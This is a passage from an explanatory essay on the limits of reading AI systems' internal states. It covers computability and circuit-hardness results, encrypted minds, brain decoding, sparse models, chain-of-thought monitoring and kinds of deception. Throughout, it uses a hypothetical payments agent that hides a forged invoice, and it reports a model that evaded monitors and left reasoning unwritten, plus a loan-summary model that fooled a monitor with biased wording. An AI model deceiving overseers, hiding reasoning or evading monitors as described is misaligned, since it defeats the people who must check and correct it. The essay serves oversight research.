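But he found the pattern after seeing what the neuron responded to. The evidence would have been stronger if he had started from a description of the neuron and correctly predicted that it would respond to a scrambled address it hadn't been tested on. For the payments agent, the equivalent would be to predict, before a genuine invoice arrives, that the agent will hide it for a reason no clerk would have.

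## Limits that better tools cannot remove

Engineers could reduce most of the obstacles described so far with better dictionaries, faster chips or more accurate verbalizers. Some obstacles would remain however good the tools became. As noted earlier, if nothing about Karl determines which of two readings is right, no instrument can find out. Other obstacles come from mathematics and logic, and affect even a reader who can see every number inside the subject.

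### No checker works on every program

In 1951 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved a theorem about properties of what programs do, such as never paying a forged invoice. If some programs have the property and others don't, no program can examine every possible program and always tell correctly whether it has the property. (Properties of a program's text, such as containing the word "invoice", are easy to check.)

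The proof relies on an older result. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. Now imagine that a company sells a perfect checker for forged payments, and that someone wants to know whether a program called Q ever stops. They write a new program with two instructions:

1. Run Q, without access to the bank.
2. Pay a forged invoice.

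The new program pays the invoice if Q stops, and otherwise never reaches the second instruction. We could therefore use the checker's verdict to tell whether Q, or any other program put in its place, stops. Turing showed that no method can do this for every program, so the perfect checker can't exist. A perfect checker for beliefs can't exist either, because the second instruction could instead start an agent that believes an invoice is forged.

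So nobody will build a mind reader that works on every possible program and never errs or gives up. An auditor with one agent and one invoice needs much less. A transformer does a limited amount of arithmetic for each token, and the operator can cap the number of tokens, so every run ends and the auditor can run a copy on the invoice to see what it does. A program could also find out whether the agent would hide a forgery on any input by trying every input up to the length the model accepts. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out this search, but it would take far too long.

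The theorem also allows for a checker that sometimes answers "don't know". A company that used only agents that its checker had cleared would reject some harmless ones, but it would never approve a dangerous one.

### Finding the smallest circuit

If time is the real constraint, we need to know how fast the work grows with the size of the network. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) answered this for a range of questions about circuits (sets of neurons that produce some behaviour). They studied multilayer perceptrons, which make up a large part of every transformer.

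One problem in interpretability is to find the smallest set of neurons that still produces the network's answer to a particular input when all the other neurons are off. Testing one set takes a single run, but a network of 60 neurons has about 10¹⁸ sets, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take 37 years. With 90 neurons, it would take 39 billion years.

A cleverer method might skip most of the sets. But Adolfi and colleagues proved that deciding whether a set below a given size exists is NP-complete. A method that was fast on every network would also give fast solutions to thousands of other problems that have defeated computer scientists for decades. Here are some of their results:

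| Question about a network | Difficulty in the worst case |
|---|---|
| Which neurons respond strongly to every example of a concept and weakly to every counterexample? | easy |
| Which neurons are enough for this answer, if the set may include superfluous ones? | easy |
| Does this answer survive the removal of any few neurons from a given group? | easy while the group is small |
| Is there a set below a given size that is enough for this answer? | hard |
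| Is there a set below a given size whose removal changes this answer? | hard |
| Is there a set below a given size that is enough for *every* input? | probably harder still |

The last question is harder because even checking a proposed set is difficult. The set has to match the full network on inputs nobody has tried. Lowering the standard doesn't help much, because under standard assumptions no fast method can guarantee a set close to the smallest one or find the smallest with high probability. The difficulty remains in shallower networks.

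The second question in the table is easy because a reader can start with the whole network and remove neurons one at a time until the answer changes. With 90 neurons, that takes at most 90 runs. The neurons left just before the change are enough to produce the answer, and the reader knows one of them whose removal from that set changes it.

The result can still mislead. Suppose the payments agent flags an invoice when neuron C is active or when A and B are both active, and all three are active now. A reader who removes C first will see no change. Removing A next changes the answer, so the reader reports a circuit of 89 neurons in which A is essential. But C alone would have been enough to flag the invoice, and removing A from the full network would have changed nothing. A reader who began with a different neuron would have reported a different circuit. Adolfi and colleagues think a popular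 automated method for finding circuits has this weakness, which would explain why its results vary so much between tasks and often fail on new inputs.

Brain scientists would face a similar problem. Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) argue in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition* that searching for circuits would remain intrinsically hard even if approximate answers were enough and many of the usual obstacles to studying a brain were removed.

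These results all concern the worst case. To prove that a problem is hard, mathematicians typically build networks that encode difficult puzzles, and training may never produce anything like them. Finding the shortest delivery route is also hard in the worst case, yet companies plan routes every day. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes circuits easier to find, but they think the evidence so far is against it, because existing methods often give conflicting results. The small circuits that Arora and colleagues found for grammar are more encouraging. Nobody knows whether they are the smallest possible, but an auditor rarely needs the smallest. The hardness results give buyers reason to doubt any maker's promise that a tool always finds the true circuit.

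### A mind under encryption

One can imagine a network deliberately made unreadable with homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. A simple version can add numbers from 0 to 99. The owner of the data hides each number by adding a random secret number and keeping only the last two digits.

| | True number | Secret number | What the computer sees |
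|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 37 | 57 |
| Second | 30 | 81 | 11 |
| Sum | 50 | 18 | 68 |

The computer adds 57 and 11 to get 68. The owner adds the secret numbers, keeps the last two digits (18), subtracts them from 68 and gets 50. The numbers the computer adds reveal nothing about the true numbers, because 57, for example, could stand for anything from 0 to 99. Craig Gentry discovered a much more complicated method, *fully* homomorphic encryption, that works for any calculation.

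A language model is a calculation, so a company could in theory run the payments agent this way, with its weights and activations encrypted throughout. A reader could record every number and repeat every run, and might even know that the program was a transformer with 62 layers, since this kind of encryption doesn't necessarily hide the program. But a practical probe trained on the encrypted activations would do no better than guessing, however many labelled examples it had, because a probe that did better would be a way of breaking the encryption.

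In *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes a more extreme case, which he credits to his former student Andy Drucker. Someone encrypts a simulation of your brain and hides the only key in another galaxy. To everyone in our galaxy, the computer running it seems to be shuffling random strings. Aaronson asks whether it is producing your consciousness.

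In *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications*, jessicata (2025) argues that an encrypted simulation of a person could still have beliefs after the key is destroyed and nobody can read them. Suppose that an ordinary digital simulation of a person has beliefs. If we encrypt it and keep the key on the desk, we can decrypt the output and get everything the person would have written, including papers about consciousness, so it would be odd to say that no thinking took place. Moving the key a centimetre further away shouldn't change whether the simulation has beliefs, and repeating that step takes the key a light year away. Destroying the key there shouldn't change this either, because nothing here would be different.

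The physical facts still fix what the encrypted mind believes, and a reader with unlimited time could try every key. If there are 2¹²⁸ keys and a computer tries a billion billion of them a second, trying them all takes about 11 trillion years. So the mind is "readable in principle" only in the sense that its beliefs follow from the physical facts. An auditor needs to be able to work out those beliefs in a reasonable time, and the earlier argument from physical facts to readable minds supports at most the claim that they follow from the facts.

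The example relies on a kind of encryption that nobody has proved secure, although cryptographers generally believe that some versions are. A philosopher could also deny that an encrypted simulation thinks. J Bostock, commenting on jessicata's post, suggests that because encryption only rearranges a system's states, an observer who can build a causal model of the ordinary mind might be able to build the same model of the encrypted one. But the reader of an encrypted mind already has a causal model, which consists of the numbers and the rules for changing them. The reader doesn't know what the numbers represent, and encryption makes it hard to find the right way to group them.

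The example also has little bearing on the models that companies run today, because their operators hold the weights unencrypted. And an encrypted agent can't pay anyone until something decrypts its command to the bank, so an auditor could inspect its commands even if its thinking stayed hidden. But cryptographers have proved that, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as they seem, even unencrypted networks can have properties that no efficient test will detect.

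### Reasons behind coincidences

Training isn't designed to encrypt anything, and whatever a network does strikingly well arguably has a reason somewhere in its structure. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed a similar general principle for mathematics, that an apparently outrageous coincidence always has a reason. For example, each digit seems to make up about 10% of the decimal expansion of π. If 3 turned out to make up 11%, mathematicians would expect somebody to find out why.

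The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into an exact conjecture about reversible circuits. (These circuits turn one string of bits into another of the same length, and no two inputs give the same output. They have nothing to do with circuits of neurons.) Take a circuit that works on 30 bits. About a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambles its inputs thoroughly, each of these has one chance in 1,024 of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we should expect this to happen about a thousand times. The chance that it never happens is roughly 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵:

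(1 − 1/1,024)^(2²⁰) ≈ 10⁻⁴⁴⁵

Some circuits do have this property. A circuit that flips every bit is one, because an input that ends in ten zeros gives an output that ends in ten ones. That reason is short and easy to check. According to the conjecture, there is one fast checking program that would do for all such circuits:

- for every circuit with the property, there is a reasonably short explanation that the program accepts
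- for 99% of random circuits, there is no explanation that the program accepts

"No input makes the agent hide a forgery" is the same type of claim, because it requires that something never happen across a vast number of inputs.

The 99% figure makes the conjecture weaker than it looks. With 100%, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which would imply that every true "never" of this kind has a short proof. Most computer scientists doubt that. The program in the conjecture may, in rare cases, accept an explanation for a circuit that lacks the property, so passing the check would be good evidence but not a proof. Compact proofs, by contrast, have to allow for the possibility that every unexplained effect pushes in the same direction.

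The Alignment Research Center cares about this conjecture because a trained network's success at its task is also a striking coincidence compared with a random network's performance. If the conjecture is right, it is reasonable to hope that the network's structure explains its success. But the organisation doesn't expect people to understand the explanation. It wants explanations that programs can use, for example to estimate the risk of rare disasters or to detect when a network produces a familiar output for an unfamiliar reason. A program could use such an explanation to alert the employer about the payments agent, even if the explanation didn't refer to beliefs or plans.

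The conjecture is also about which explanations exist, so it could be true even if nobody can find them. The encrypted mind is consistent with it, because a short explanation of how that mind works would include the key, and anyone with the key could check the explanation quickly.

Nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) suggest testing the idea on wide neural networks with random weights, which are closer to what an auditor cares about. A coincidence is only outrageous if the network's outputs for different inputs are nearly independent. They showed that this requires each neuron to apply a nonlinear function that averages to zero on bell-curve inputs. ReLU never gives a negative result, so it doesn't qualify unless it is shifted down. In the informal note *refuting NCP*,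 awestover doubts that the principle holds in general, but expects it to hold for many systems that have a shorter description.

The Alignment Research Center wrote that a refutation might make it lose faith in the explainability of networks. In 2025 it moved to a more concrete goal, which its *Competing with sampling* describes as learning more about a network's outputs than random sampling would reveal. *Low probability estimation*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, presents the conjecture behind this goal, which is that an algorithm that uses a network's structure should be able to match or beat any estimate made by running the network on random inputs. This would matter most for rare behaviour. If the agent hides one forgery in a billion, a million random tests will probably miss it.

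### Telling the subject what it will do

A reader can have the key, the explanation and unlimited time, and still be unable to tell the subject what the subject will do next. Suppose the employer announces each morning which of two invoices, A or B, the payments agent will pay first, and that the agent always does the opposite. Call A 0 and B 1. If the employer announces p, the agent chooses 1 − p, so the announcement is right only if

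p = 1 − p

The solution is one half, which isn't one of the invoices, and knowing more about the agent's weights won't help. The problem affects only predictions that reach the agent. If the employer writes "B" on a piece of paper and puts it in a drawer before announcing A, the written prediction will be right every time.

An announced prediction can be correct if its subject is less contrary. Suppose publishing a poll loses a candidate some votes because supporters relax, so that the candidate's actual share is 66% minus a fifth of the published forecast. A pollster who publishes 55% will be right, since 66 − 11 = 55. Herbert Simon showed that such forecasts can exist when people respond gradually, meaning that a small change in the forecast produces only a small change in the vote. But if the candidate gets 45% whenever the forecast is above 50%, and 55% otherwise, every forecast is wrong.

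According to Takács, Karl Popper introduced this type of argument in 1950 and derived from Kurt Gödel's work in logic that one cannot predict oneself. Donald MacKay was more interested in what the subject can believe. If a scientist predicts from a woman's brain state that she will order soup, and she hears and believes the prediction, her brain is no longer in the state the scientist measured. A prediction that allowed for her reaction would also have to allow for her reaction to that new prediction, and so on.

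Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argues that even a secret prediction can fail. A motorist whose insurer turns him down can guess what the insurer expects, and may then drive more carefully. The general case is a subject who wants above all to prove the predictor wrong, knows everything the predictor knows, and has time to do the same calculation before choosing. If the information implies that the subject will turn left, the subject can work that out and turn right. So the information must either be false or imply nothing about the choice. Scriven concludes that such behaviour is unpredictable in principle, even if every event has a cause.

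Scriven argues that knowing the subject will always do something other than what the predictor expects rules out only one option. If there are 100 options, knowing that the subject won't choose number 37 is little help in predicting the choice. With just two options, ruling one out reveals the choice, but only to a third person whom the subject isn't also trying to outwit.

Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, found that Scriven's argument has a hidden premise, that the predictor and the subject can both have enough computing steps to finish their calculations. The predictor has to calculate what the subject will do, including the subject's own calculations about the predictor, and the subject has to calculate what the predictor will conclude. How much computing each needs therefore depends on how much the other does. Suppose each needs at least one step more than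 the other has. If the predictor has 1,000 steps, the subject needs 1,001, but then the predictor would have needed 1,002. For any predictor there could be a subject with enough steps, and for any subject there could be a predictor with enough, but there may be no pair in which both have enough, just as no two numbers are each larger than the other.

If only the predictor finishes, the prediction is correct. If only the subject finishes, the predictor has to guess, and its failure shows only that it needed more computing power. Lewis and Richardson also consider a subject who can calculate for as long as necessary. If the predictor could do the same, neither would ever finish unless the hidden premise were true. Lewis and Richardson don't accept that endless calculation is possible, even in principle.

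The reply seems right for secret predictions, and it is good news for an auditor who keeps the readings private and has more computing power than the agent. It doesn't rescue the announcement about the two invoices, because an agent that hears the prediction has nothing to calculate. (Two programs that can read each other have the problem in both directions.)

A reading of the agent's present plan can be correct even if the agent changes the plan after seeing the reading. Suppose the agent learns that the employer knows about its plan to hide the forgery, and then discloses the forgery in its summary. The employer may not mind, since the summary is now honest, but can no longer use what the agent did to check whether the reader was right.

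## Why some minds are easier to read than others

If a human clerk had hidden the forged invoice, the employer could learn much less about the clerk's thinking, because nobody can record, repeat or edit a brain's activity the way an operator can a network's. Some networks are also easier to read than others, because researchers can train a network to be legible if they accept the drawbacks. The table compares a living brain with an ordinary language model and with a weight-sparse model, a network whose training forces nearly all its connections to zero.

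| | Living human brain | Ordinary language model | Weight-sparse model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the state | a few hundred electrodes, or a scan of blood flow | every number | every number |
| Exact repetition | impossible | possible | possible |
| Intervention | crude, and rarely allowed | any number, at any moment | the same, with fewer connections to trace |
| Stability | signals drift within a session | weights stay fixed after training | weights stay fixed after training |
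| Number of parts | about 86 billion neurons | up to trillions of weights, nearly all in use | as few as 1 weight in 1,000 in use |

Every copy of a model also has the same weights, so a probe trained on one copy works on all of them until the company releases a new model. The brain decoders described below had to be trained separately on each person.

### Decoding a silent sentence

The most direct attempts to read verbal thought use implants. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (2025), Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues worked with four people who could no longer speak clearly because of a stroke or ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Each had 256 to 384 tiny electrodes in the brain, mostly in areas that control movement, which is at most one electrode for every 200 million of the brain's neurons.

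Implants of this kind usually require people to try to speak aloud, which is tiring. Kunz and colleagues tested whether saying the words silently was enough. Three participants silently said given sentences at their own pace, and a computer decoded them in real time. The usual score is the word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words in the sentence. With a vocabulary of 50 words, the rates were 14%, 24% and 33%. With 125,000 words, which two participants tried, they ranged from 26% to 54%.

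The participants were trying hard to be understood. The decoders had also trained on up to an hour of inner speech and on earlier recordings of attempts to speak aloud.

Kunz and colleagues then looked for unprompted inner speech. One participant memorised three arrows, such as up, right, up, and then moved a joystick in those directions. A decoder using signals from a speech area of her brain could tell different sequences apart more often than chance, presumably because she was repeating the directions to herself. It did no better than chance when she had only one arrow to remember, or when she saw the movements drawn as a line. The signal was also stronger when the researchers told her to remember the arrows as words than when they told her to picture them. So whether an implant in this area can read a memory depends partly on how the person chooses to remember it. The effect was weaker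 in a second participant.

Free thought was much harder to decode. When participants thought about something verbal, such as a favourite film quotation, the decoder produced more words than when they tried to clear their minds, but most of the output was gibberish. The researchers didn't publish the sentences because they couldn't tell whether any matched what the participants had been thinking.

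Some of the variation may come from how vividly people talk to themselves. Cohen and Zhang (2026), in *Cortical activity increases in speech motor areas*, had eight people in a scanner repeat syllables in their heads, either softly or loudly. Activity in speech areas was higher when the inner voice seemed louder. This wasn't a decoding experiment, but it suggests that someone with a faint inner voice would be harder to read than someone with a loud one. Even a perfect transcript of a person's inner speech would leave out their attitudes toward what they were saying.

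### Captions from a scanner

Thoughts that never become words need a different method. In *Mind captioning*, Horikawa (2025) scanned six people while they watched short videos and later while they recalled them. The scanner tracked blood flow, which follows neural activity with a delay of several seconds.

Other people had written captions for the videos, and a language model had turned each caption into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Horikawa trained a linear decoder to predict these numbers from a viewer's scan. For a new video, the decoder predicted the numbers from the scan, and a program searched for text that matched them. The program started from a meaningless placeholder. In each of 100 rounds, a second language model suggested words to add or replace, and the program kept the versions whose numbers were closest to the prediction.

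When people watched videos, the finished text identified the right video out of 100 about half the time, compared with 1% by chance. The method also generated descriptions of videos people were only remembering. But each test averaged scans from five repetitions of the same video or memory, so it couldn't have detected a passing thought.

Like a natural language autoencoder, this method chooses text by how well it matches a set of numbers, so the language model might be producing sensible sentences that the brain data doesn't support. Horikawa checked for this by training decoders on captions with their words shuffled. The resulting text was incoherent, though many of its words suited the video. If the language model had been creating the structure by itself, the text should have stayed coherent. In the main experiment, shuffling the words of a finished description also made it match the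 decoded numbers less well. This is good evidence that the scans contained some information about who was doing what to whom, such as whether a bird was eating a snake or the reverse. The participants spoke Japanese and the text was in English, so the method probably wasn't just picking up words they were saying to themselves.

A caption comes closer to a complete claim than a list of concepts does, but it lacks an attitude too.

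### A chip with nothing hidden

Better implants and scanners would give neuroscientists more data, but it isn't obvious that more data would be enough. Jonas and Kording had all the data they could want about their video-game processor, and could repeat any run and change any part. Removing transistors one at a time misled them, as described earlier, and the other standard methods did little better:

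| Method | What it found | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their wiring | several types | there is only one physical type |
| Comparing each transistor's switching with the brightness of the latest pixel | a few transistors with a strong response | the examples have no direct role in setting brightness |
| Averaging the activity of whole regions | rhythms that resemble brain waves | the rhythms are by-products |
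| Testing whether one region's past helps to predict another's future | some true influences | it also missed an obvious one |
| Looking for a few patterns that summarise all 3,510 transistors | patterns that match the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory | both signals are real, but they reveal little about how the chip processes information |

The brightness result applies to probes too, since one trained on those transistors would have scored well.

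Complete data was still useful, since the wiring diagram made the simulation possible. Jonas and Kording also note that if somebody could guess the right structure, the guess would be reasonably easy to test. Full access to a system makes ideas about it easy to test, but somebody still has to come up with them, as the chip's engineers did before the chip existed.

The experiment was harsher than necessary, because the chip was only starting up three games. Jonas and Kording say that removing transistors might have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. Someone studying a language model can do something similar by running it on thousands of prompts that differ in a single fact. The Texas and California experiment worked partly because the researchers could choose such a simple question.

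### Networks trained to be legible

Another way to make guessing easier is to train a network with fewer connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small models this way to continue Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. They tightened the limit gradually, until only about 1 weight in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models. When each neuron has only a few connections, a concept can't easily be spread across hundreds of neurons, so training favors keeping each concept in one place.

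To measure legibility, the researchers gave the models 20 simple tasks with two possible answers. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could perform it with every other part of the model fixed at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

In one task, the model has to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening mark of either kind, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention mechanism uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. Removing only this circuit ruined the model's performance on the task.

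A second circuit shows what this kind of understanding is good for. The model has to end a list with one closing bracket, or with two if the list is inside another list. To find out how deeply nested the list is, the circuit *averages* a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far and compares the result with a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15:

| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Closing brackets predicted |
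|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short simple list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | one (right) |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | two (right) |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | one (wrong) |
| Simple list after a comment with three stray brackets | 4 | 20 | 0.20 | two (wrong) |

These numbers are made up, but Gao and colleagues predicted both kinds of mistake from the circuit and then found them in the full model. Long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability. Someone who knew only that the model was good at closing brackets would have had no reason to expect either kind.

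Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power, both to train and to run, as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the best ordinary ones, and they have had trouble keeping models legible beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Understanding each circuit also took about a day of a researcher's time, even though they had picked circuits that looked simple. An auditor may not know which task to look at. Without examples of the task, Gao and colleagues could probably have found the quotation-mark circuit, but not the bracket circuit, whose parts have hundreds of other connections.

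One way around the extra computation that sparse models need is to use one as a guide to an ordinary model. The researchers trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate the activations of each into those of the other. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark, translated the change and applied it to the ordinary model, which then became much more likely to use the other mark. The method had a weaker effect on a second task. The researchers suggest training a bridged model on a narrow but important subject, such as deception, instead of on everything the ordinary model can do.

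A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), looks at single weights. In a model where 999 of every 1,000 weights are zero, nearly all the weights are trivial to explain, because a zero does nothing. More interestingly, a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can also be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. If Cammarata is right that most neurons in ordinary models already have one recognisable job, there may be less reason to accept the drawbacks of sparsity. But such a neuron can still have thousands of connections, and sparse training removes most of them.

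### Why hard problems end up in writing

Companies rely much more on the chain of thought, the reasoning that most recent models write out before answering. It takes companies no extra work to obtain, and anyone with access can read it. The text is informative for two separate reasons. The transformer's design forces long reasoning to pass through tokens, and training leads the model to use those tokens as ordinary language.

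A transformer passes each token through its layers only once, so a result that appears at layer 60 can return to layer 1 only if the model outputs it as a token and takes that token as input. A calculation with more successive steps than the layers allow therefore has to pass through the text.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, give this limit a number. Opaque serial depth is the longest series of simple operations, each of which needs the result of the one before, that a model can perform between one readable point and the next. Adding four numbers has a depth of two, because a machine can add two pairs at the same time and then add the results. Adding n numbers has a depth of log₂ n, rounded up. For Gemma 3 27B, they calculate that

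opaque serial depth ≤ 11,322 + 20 × log₂(number of tokens)

At the model's maximum of about 131,000 tokens, the logarithm is 17 and the limit is 11,662 operations in series. Each operation is as small as adding or multiplying two numbers, so they amount to far fewer than 11,662 steps of reasoning. If the model writes 10,000 tokens first, the series can be up to 10,000 times as long, but it has to pass through a written token at every stage.

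The limit applies only to steps that must happen one after another. A model can do a great deal in parallel, and a short decision easily fits between two tokens. The payments agent might have to write a lot to reconcile 300 invoices, yet decide to leave one out of its summary without writing anything about that decision.

The habit of writing in ordinary language is less secure than the limit. Models learn it by imitating human text, but later training rewards them for reaching right answers, which they might do just as well in a private shorthand. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think this later training has so far shaped the reasoning less than imitation has, but that this may change if companies do much more of it.

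### What the writing leaves out

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was less informative than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. For the tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a second model, the monitor, read Astra's reasoning and answered a question about what Astra had done. In some tests, for example, the researchers added a hint to a problem and the monitor had to say whether the hint had influenced the answer. The score is essentially

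share of real cases the monitor detects × share of other cases it clears

A monitor that detects 80% of real cases and clears 90% of the others scores 0.72, and one that flags every case scores zero.

Astra's reasoning led to lower scores than Sol's at most lengths, mainly because Astra wrote less and more often wrote nothing or almost nothing. The gap mostly closed when Astra's reasoning was longer, but it remained on two sets of problems. The researchers' changes to those problems shifted Astra's answers, but the justification in its reasoning seemed unrelated to the change. The payments agent would be doing the same if a reminder about the deadline made it pay the invoice but it mentioned only that suppliers often change banks, so that a monitor reading its reasoning would learn nothing about the deadline.

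On one of those two sets, the health questions, Astra's final answers acknowledged the added information more often than Sol's. Monitors that saw only actions and final answers generally did better with Astra than with Sol, but still worse than monitors that could read the reasoning.

Astra is also much better at following instructions about what its reasoning should look like. Among chains of thought of about 1,000 tokens, it followed such instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. In one example, Astra had to name the official known as the "masked man on the white horse" while thinking about anything else. It wrote about sunlight crossing a wooden desk, then answered correctly. The question required only a remembered fact, so Astra didn't need to write out any reasoning to find the answer. When OpenAI told Astra to hide what it was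 doing, it sometimes got past the monitors, but OpenAI found no sign that it could conceal long reasoning inside unrelated text.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, concedes that Astra could evade monitors of this kind. It adds that most of the evidence comes from tests that told the model to do so, and that Astra breaks safety and security rules less often than Sol. It also stresses the need for ways to audit a model beyond reading its written reasoning. A 2025 paper had foreseen the decline, calling chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile". Gizmodo points out that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, co-wrote that paper.

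Astra's *activations* may be no harder to read than before. A model that writes less still has to compute its answer, and a probe or a lens might find what the text leaves out.

### Reasoning in vectors

Astra's design was a separate cause of alarm. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future...*, reports that part of the model is a looped transformer, which sends its activations through the same block of layers several times before producing a token. For example, a 62-layer model that runs 20 of its layers four times does 122 layers' worth of successive work with the weights of 62. According to Kahn, studies have found that looped models can match ordinary ones with 50 to 90% less computing power.

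The concern about looping is that a model able to do more work before each token has less need to write its reasoning down. But looping leaves the chain of thought in place, and ordinary layers don't write down their results either. A larger model with 122 different layers would also do more work between tokens. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* reports Pachocki's reply that Astra doesn't have much more hidden serial depth than GPT-4 did, but still describes the design as a step towards more opaque reasoning. If Pachocki is right, looping probably explains little of the drop in monitorability. He still expects monitoring to get harder, for reasons that don't depend on the architecture.

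A limit on loops per token may not limit the total reasoning a model can do without words. In some looped designs, the early passes for one token can use what the late passes stored for previous tokens, so reasoning could continue from token to token without going through the words. Pachocki has promised more details of Astra's architecture.

A more radical design, called continuous latent chain of thought, would drop words altogether and feed the activation from the model's last layer straight back into its first layer. A token from a vocabulary of 262,000 carries at most 18 bits of information, while a vector of 5,376 numbers at 16 bits each can hold about 86,000 bits. If a model the size of Gemma 3 27B reasoned through 10,000 such vectors, it could perform more than 100 million operations in a row without producing a readable word.

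Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the vectors might be readable, perhaps with the logit lens. But every reading would depend on tools that can miss things or show things that aren't there. Written reasoning can mislead too, but it is compact and a person can check it without any tool. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could work out what happened in the attack on Hugging Face.

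The less legible designs are cheaper. Weight-sparse models raise computing costs at least 100-fold, while looping can cut them by half or more. Hidden reasoning also makes it harder for competitors to train their own models on a company's output. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, warned Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI doesn't, and urged him to lead work on an industry-wide standard with technical specifications. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has proposed that companies disclose how much unwritten reasoning their architectures allow. To support this, it has developed a way to measure opaque serial depth.

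## What a reader could learn about deception

Many people want to read an AI system's internal state mainly to find out whether it is deceiving them. But "deception" covers several different things, and each involves different beliefs and aims. Suppose the payments agent has paid the forged invoice and is writing its daily summary for the manager:

| | The summary | What the agent believes | What the agent wants |
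|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | "No invoice looked forged today" | one did | the manager to think that none did |
| Misleading | "Every invoice matched an order on file", which is true | one was forged anyway, and the manager will infer that all were genuine | the manager to draw that inference |
| Concealing | nothing about forgery | one was forged, and the manager would want to know | the manager not to find out |
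| Self-deception | "No invoice looked forged today" | none did | to finish by five, which has kept it from looking closely |

A liar says one thing and believes another. On the traditional definition, the liar also wants to be believed, though some philosophers drop this condition because some lies are too obvious to fool anyone. An agent that misleads someone with a true sentence relies on what it expects the other person to infer, so a reader that only compared the agent's sentences with its beliefs would miss the deception. An agent can also conceal something by saying nothing, and a reader would then have to distinguish deliberate silence from forgetting, or from thinking the matter too small to mention.

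In the last row, the agent's report matches its belief. Literally lying to oneself sounds impossible, because the agent would have to believe that the invoice was forged, believe that it wasn't, and intend to fool itself. The philosopher Alfred Mele argues that ordinary self-deception doesn't require any of this. Someone wants something to be true, pays more attention to the evidence for it, and ends up with one false belief. That belief would look sincere to a reader, who would have to find out how the agent came to hold it to detect the self-deception.

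### The truth and the intent

These definitions suggest a simple argument that a good enough reader would put an end to deception:

1. A deceiver has to represent the truth.
2. A deceiver also has to intend that somebody believe something else.
3. A reader can find both states.
4. So a reader would catch every deceiver.

Some evidence supports the third step. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the Jacobian lens listed "leverage" and "manipulation" in safety tests even when the model's output didn't mention them. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens also listed "secretly" and "trick".

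The first two steps apply to lying, misleading and concealing as defined above, but plenty of behaviour fools people without meeting those definitions. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) borrows a scale from research on animals. A stick insect fools predators with its shape and can't stop doing so. An opossum plays dead by instinct when it feels threatened. A poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to think. Only the poker player needs to know the truth and intend to hide it. A language model that has learned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the opossum.

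Smith and colleagues also discuss a model that summarised loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It may have worked out that this would fool the monitor, or it may just have acquired a habit of writing harshly about some people. Smith and colleagues guess that it was a habit, but say that only further investigation could settle it. Those applicants are worse off either way, but if it was a habit, a reader would find no intent to deceive.

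The third step has a different problem because a mind can contain both the truth and the idea of a lie without deceiving anyone. An agent that considers hiding the forgery but decides against it has both, and an agent that is only reading the forger's email might too. The reader also has to establish that the agent intends to deceive someone, and whom.

An intention also doesn't have to take a form that a reader could look for. Nothing in Dennett's chess program represented its habit of bringing the queen out early, and Smith and colleagues think a network could in principle deceive people in a similar way, producing each misleading answer separately, without a common mechanism. They expect at least the simpler kinds of deception to have separate mechanisms. A detector trained on one kind could then miss the others, even if it worked well on the first.

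The conclusion also requires that the reader miss nothing and that someone believe its alarms. The second requirement is harder to meet than it sounds.

### The macro and the rigged tool

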